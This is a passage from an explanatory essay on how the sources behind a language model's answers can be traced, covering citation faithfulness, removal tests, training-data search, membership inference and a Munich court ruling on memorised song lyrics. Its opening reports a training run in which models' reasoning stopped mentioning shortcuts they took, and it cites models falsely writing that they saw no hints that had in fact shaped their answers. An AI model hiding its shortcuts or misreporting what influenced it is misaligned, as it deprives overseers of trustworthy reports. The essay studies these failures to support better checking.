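The change also makes reasoning that mentions no shortcut weaker evidence that the model behaved well. If a model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take, then at the start of the run its reasoning was about nine times as likely to mention no shortcut when it had taken none as when it had taken one. By the end, it was less than three times as likely. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

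### Asking which source mattered

A direct report should be easier to check, because researchers can remove the source the model names and see whether the answer changes. In Zhou and colleagues' removal tests, even the best of the leading commercial models was often wrong about whether a user's suggestion had affected its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models falsely wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although the hints had affected their answers.

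*ProvenAI* (2026) compares a model's citations with the effect of removing each document. In its example, the model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited the right two documents out of ten. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations. This measure can overstate a document's influence on the answer, since removing a document can change which sources the model cites without affecting its conclusion that both men were American.

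Researchers can also ask a model to predict whether a missing input would change its answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) does this by giving a model only one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. Researchers can then compare the prediction with how often the answer does change. The same comparison would work for a missing document.

A model may also be able to judge which inputs ought to matter, even if it can't report which ones did. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) identified the words in mathematics problems that most affected a model's response when removed, and had the model judge which words were essential. Suppressing influential words that the model had judged inessential improved its accuracy. But these judgments concerned what the problem required, so a model could make them equally well about another model's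 response.

A model's reports about its behaviour can have the same limitation. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares questions about what a model itself would do with questions about how many of 100 capable AI agents would do it. Removing every reference to the model from the question didn't change the results. A model can apparently answer such questions from general knowledge about AI systems, so an accurate answer doesn't show that it has special access to its own workings.

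In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found that general knowledge cannot explain some of what models report about their answers. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, then asked the models whether their answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token, which depend on all the preceding text, and uses them to process later tokens. The numbers stored for the question "What is the capital of France?" therefore differ depending on whether it follows a sentence about Paris or one about snow.

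The researchers changed these stored numbers after each model had answered but before asking it about the source. When they replaced the numbers for the document, no report changed, although the models could quote the new document. When they replaced the numbers for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document, every report changed to match the other run. The reports evidently depended on something stored while the models were answering, rather than on rereading the document.

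Given a document stating that Paris is the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" and reported that the answer came from the document. They gave the same answer when given a sentence about snow instead, so removing the document would have made no difference. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers the models stored might record only that the document contained the answer, not that the models used it. They also acknowledge that their experiments do not establish how accurate such reports are in general.

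## What can be learned from outputs alone

Most people who rely on a model's answer have only the text. They can't search the model's training data or read its activations, and many never run the same question twice. Asking the model where its answer came from is not a reliable substitute for testing. The text reveals more about its source when other sources would have been less likely to lead the model to write the same words.

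### The same text from two sources

Suppose a prompt contains a document naming Berlin as the capital of Germany. In one run the model takes "Berlin" from the document, and in another it recalls it from training. Both times it writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites the document. Any procedure that takes only this text as input, such as a careful reader, an entailment classifier or a language model acting as a judge, must give the same verdict for both runs, so it must be wrong about where the answer came from in one of them. A better judge wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show which source the model used. Wallat and colleagues make the same point with their own version of the Berlin example.

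The argument applies only to texts that the model could write either way. It leaves open how likely the model is to write a given text in each case, and this determines how much evidence the text provides about its source:

likelihood ratio = P(t | the model used the document) / P(t | the model did not use it)

The ratio is close to 1 for "Berlin", because the model writes it almost every time with or without the document. When the fact is obscure, using the document usually changes the probability of some texts a lot, so their ratios are far from 1.

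### Behaviour over many runs

Van Dort and Heuss claim more strongly that faithfulness "is not observable from input-output behavior alone" and that researchers must therefore look inside the model. For a single output, this follows from the argument above. But a model's input-output behaviour also includes its responses to other inputs. If an experimenter replaces "Kampala" in a document with an invented name and the model answers with that name, she knows without looking inside the model that this answer came from the document. Van Dort and Heuss themselves make a similar comparison when they run each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one.

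Removal tests miss a source when another would have been enough, and some differences would not show up in any rerun. For example, two programs might answer questions from a one-sentence document. The first always copies the answer from the document. The second compares the document with its memory, then copies the answer from memory if they agree and from the document if they don't. Both always give the document's answer, so no series of prompts could tell them apart. But when the document correctly names Kampala and the second program's memory agrees, only the first program copies the word from the document.

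Van Dort and Heuss are therefore right if using a document means copying from it. But if a document counts as used whenever a different document would have led to a different answer, both programs used it, and reruns can show that they did. The second definition is enough for a user who wants to know whether an error in the document would have affected the answer she received.

We could tell the two programs apart by looking inside them, but real models are harder to interpret. Van Dort and Heuss note that activation patching identifies components that affect citation but doesn't show how information travels between them. Because they compared only the bracket with the full stop, they also couldn't always tell whether a component made the model more likely to cite or less likely to end the sentence.

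### What different observers can conclude

| What the observer has | What this can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One output | What the model asserts and which sources it names | The source, unless the observer recognises something unusual in the text |
| The output and the cited documents | Whether the documents support the answer, and probable use if both contain the same unusual detail | Whether the model used a document that contains only common knowledge |
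| The output and the training corpus | Whether the same words or facts were available in training | Whether those texts influenced the answer |
| Freedom to rerun the model with changed inputs | Whether the answer depends on a part of the prompt | Which source the model used when several were enough, and which training texts taught it the fact |
| Access to internals | Which components affect the answer or citation, and often whether the answer came from memory or the prompt | Whether tests built on clear cases still work when memory and the prompt agree |

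Having one of these kinds of access doesn't guarantee having another. A chatbot user can rerun a question as often as she likes but usually can't see the training data, while someone with an open training corpus may have only one saved output. Combining them helps because one can often rule out an explanation that another leaves open.

### Telltale content

Suppose a user asks when a village museum opened. The search step retrieves a guidebook page that misprints 1878 as 1887, and the model answers "1887". Suppose also that a model that used the page would repeat the misprint 90 per cent of the time, while a model that didn't use it would make the same mistake once in a thousand times (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. If the model was equally likely to have used the page or not before we saw the answer, the odds that it did are now 900 to 1.

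If the page had given the right year, the answer would have been much weaker evidence that the model used the page. A model that used the page might answer "1878" 90 per cent of the time, and one relying on memory might do so 45 per cent of the time, so the answer would be only twice as likely if the model had used the page. Independent sources tend to agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake, which is also why scholars use shared copying errors to work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which.

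The ratio is 900 only if coincidence is the only alternative to the model having used the page. But the guidebook may have taken its misprint from a website that was also in the model's training data. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model learned the wrong year from that website, and that if it did, it would also repeat the error 90 per cent of the time. A model that didn't use the page would then answer "1887" about 4.6 per cent of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 20. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from this possible second source. A longer or stranger misprint would do little to remove that doubt, but searching for other places where the misprint appears might help.

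An experimenter can rule out other sources for a fact by inventing it. If she makes up a museum and draws its opening year at random, the model can't have learned the year elsewhere. But a telltale detail is evidence only about its own source. If the answer also describes the museum's collection correctly, the model may have taken that description from another document or from memory.

### Long exact passages

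A long passage that matches a source word for word is telltale because there are so many other ways the text could have continued. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, express this as a bound. Let 𝒫 be the set of prompts someone tries and 𝒰 the set of outputs that could plausibly follow them. If those outputs are about equally likely beforehand, the chance that a model never trained on the passage produces it anyway is at most roughly

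|𝒫| / |𝒰|

For example, if each of 50 tokens could plausibly have been either of two, there are 2⁵⁰ possible passages, or about 10¹⁵. Even after a million prompts, the chance of producing the right one by accident would be about one in a billion. But if the prompt is "1 2 3 4", the continuation "5 6 7 8" is no evidence about training, because hardly any other continuation is plausible. A passage is also no evidence about training if the prompt already contained it.

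Ruling out chance doesn't show which text the model learned a passage from. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models and looked for 50-token sequences in the training data that a model could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. They deleted these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of them. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. Most of the surviving sequences had near-copies or shorter overlapping pieces elsewhere in the data, and some followed a simple pattern such as counting.

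The researchers chose these sequences because the original models completed all of them. An exact completion was therefore at most about 2.5 times as likely when the training data included the exact sequence as when it didn't (1 / 0.40), but about 100 times as likely as when the near-copies were removed too (1 / 0.01). A reproduced passage is strong evidence that the model trained on some version of the text, but much weaker evidence that it trained on a particular copy.

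Liu and colleagues also got models to reproduce texts that were absent from the training data under the usual definition, by which a text is present if it shares a run of some minimum length with the data. One method was to train on many overlapping fragments of a text, each too short to count as a match. A developer could then truthfully state that the data contained no match of that length, even though the model could recite the text.

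### Searching an open training corpus

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* describes a tool that compares an answer from one of these models with all of its training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear, word for word, in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence.
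2. Keep the most unusual runs. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a run's tokens in the training data and keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each run, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge runs that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with the keyword search BM25, using the question and answer as the query.

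The search is fast because the developers sorted the corpus in advance, so the tool can look up a run of words the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data, and a user could follow a link to the original web page and judge how reliable it was.

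The tool's developers warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. A matching page may not support the answer because the words around the match can reverse its meaning, as in "It is a myth that...". A match also doesn't show influence, since many ordinary phrases will appear somewhere in trillions of tokens, regardless of what the model learned them from. If a phrase occurs in thousands of documents, the tool shows a random sample of ten, which may leave out the most influential ones. The texts that most influence a factual answer often don't state the fact.

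Another of the developers' examples shows how hard it is to infer that training data influenced an output. While solving a competition problem, OLMo wrote out the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the same line appeared in its training data. The model may have memorised the line, or it may have learned the method and worked out the result. A correct calculation looks the same in both cases, so the output alone can't show which happened.

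A missing match doesn't rule out influence either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which variables and other items had been renamed. The tool did well on 7-token snippets, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method, HST, at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other documents also contain.

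Searching the training data can still strengthen an inference from telltale content. If the museum's wrong opening year doesn't appear there, the model is unlikely to have learned it in training, and the likelihood ratio rises from 20 back towards 900.

### Guessing what was in the training data

When the training data is secret, researchers sometimes use membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method checks whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method for models that return only text. The method gives the model the beginning of a document, collects many continuations and measures how closely they resemble the actual text that follows.

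Anyone who uses such a test to accuse a developer needs to know its false-positive rate, which is how often it would flag the text if the model had not trained on it. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can establish this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it directly would mean training the same model many times without the text and counting how often the test still flagged the text. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and the training would cost too much.

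One substitute is to run the test on texts published after the model's training ended, but these differ from older texts in other ways. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles written since the start of 2023. A simple classifier that used only the words in the articles, and not the model, identified 94.7 per cent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the newer ones. A membership test could therefore score well on this benchmark just by detecting an article's age.

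Another substitute is to compare a published text with unpublished alternatives that the author might equally well have released. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, so that Harry Potter might have been called Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of her novels would still assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles that people wrote about him after the books were published. For the same reason, a model's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that it was trained on the book, although some authors who sued OpenAI relied on such summaries.

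A test can have a valid false-positive rate if the author plans it before publication. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random nine-digit number to a news article, for instance in the hidden code of the web page. The author can later rank all billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. A model that never saw the real number would place it in the top 10 million at most 1 per cent of the time. In general, the false-positive rate for a place in the top k of N equally likely candidates is at most k/N. The number should be meaningless and hard to notice, because the test requires that nobody repeats it elsewhere. Watermarks, which hide a random statistical pattern in the author's choice of words, work on a similar principle.

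In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) add a step to existing tests that is meant to limit the expected share of false accusations among all accusations. They acknowledge that such guarantees are difficult because the distribution of the data is usually unknown. In a dispute over a commercial model, the accuser would presumably still have to show that the guarantee's assumptions held for that model.

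Researchers who control the training data can at least measure how well the tests work. Wang and colleagues used models whose developers had shuffled the training texts and published their order, along with copies of the models saved partway through training. Each copy had been trained on the texts used before it was saved but not on those scheduled for later. Because the texts had been shuffled, the two groups were otherwise alike, and classifiers given only the texts could not distinguish them.

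On this fairer comparison, six published tests did no better than chance on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The usual measure is the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random outside text. Guessing would give 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.487 to 0.513. When set to flag 1 per cent of outside texts, the tests flagged 0.6 to 2.5 per cent of training texts, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 0.6 to 2.5. The highest figure came from one test on the smallest model.

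Tests that use more compute do better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters, each on a random half of a collection of texts, so about half of the comparison models had seen any given text. They then used these models to estimate a likelihood ratio, which measures whether the target model's loss on a text is more typical of models that had seen it or of models that had not.

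With 128 comparison models and ordinary training, in which a model sees each text once, the results ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on the same scale. Larger models were not consistently easier to test. A model with 85 million parameters scored highest, and one with about a billion scored 0.553. Repeating the training texts made more difference than model size. A model with 44 million parameters scored 0.620 after training once on all its texts, and 0.744 after training twice on half as many.

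These results show that models retain some information about which texts they trained on, even though tests that need less computation failed to detect it. But an outsider can't train 128 comparison versions of a commercial model, and all the models in both studies are small by current standards. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily their test detected a text and how easily the model could be made to reproduce it, so failing to detect a text doesn't mean the model can't reproduce it. And even a perfect membership test would show only that a text was in the training data, not that it influenced a particular answer.

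### Song lyrics in a Munich court

In November 2025 a German court ruled on what can be inferred about a model from text it reproduces. GEMA, which manages music rights for songwriters and publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, and it replied with altered versions of the lyrics. ChatGPT did not search the web, and the lawyers had switched off web search in the customised versions they used.

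The court lists the lyrics' presence in the training data among the facts of the case, rather than inferring it from these outputs. It compared the original lyrics with the models' replies to simple prompts and inferred that the models had memorised the lyrics. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. It then held that memorising them in a model counts as reproducing them under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

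OpenAI objected that an output can't show that a model contains a copy. It argued that training had adjusted the model's parameters but no identifiable piece of data held the lyrics, and that the probability of a particular sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt. The court replied that nobody needed to point to a separate piece of data if the lyrics were present in the parameters. Experiments on outputs can't settle whether that makes the model a copy in law. The case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before a higher court.

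The court's factual inference is much easier to defend. The prompts named the songs without quoting them, ChatGPT had not searched the web, and the lyrics were too long to reproduce by accident, so training is the only plausible source. The alterations don't change this, because a long text that is mostly correct is still very unlikely to arise by chance. The argument is weaker for short extracts, and OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT reproduced only fragments of two of the songs, "36 Grad" and "Männer".

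The outputs also can't show which copy of the lyrics the models learned from. According to the judgment, a model may reproduce a text because it appeared on many websites. This didn't matter for GEMA's claim, which concerned the lyrics regardless of their source. But a lyrics website owner who wanted to prove that a model had learned "Männer" from her page would need something more distinctive in the output, such as a misprint that appears only on her page.
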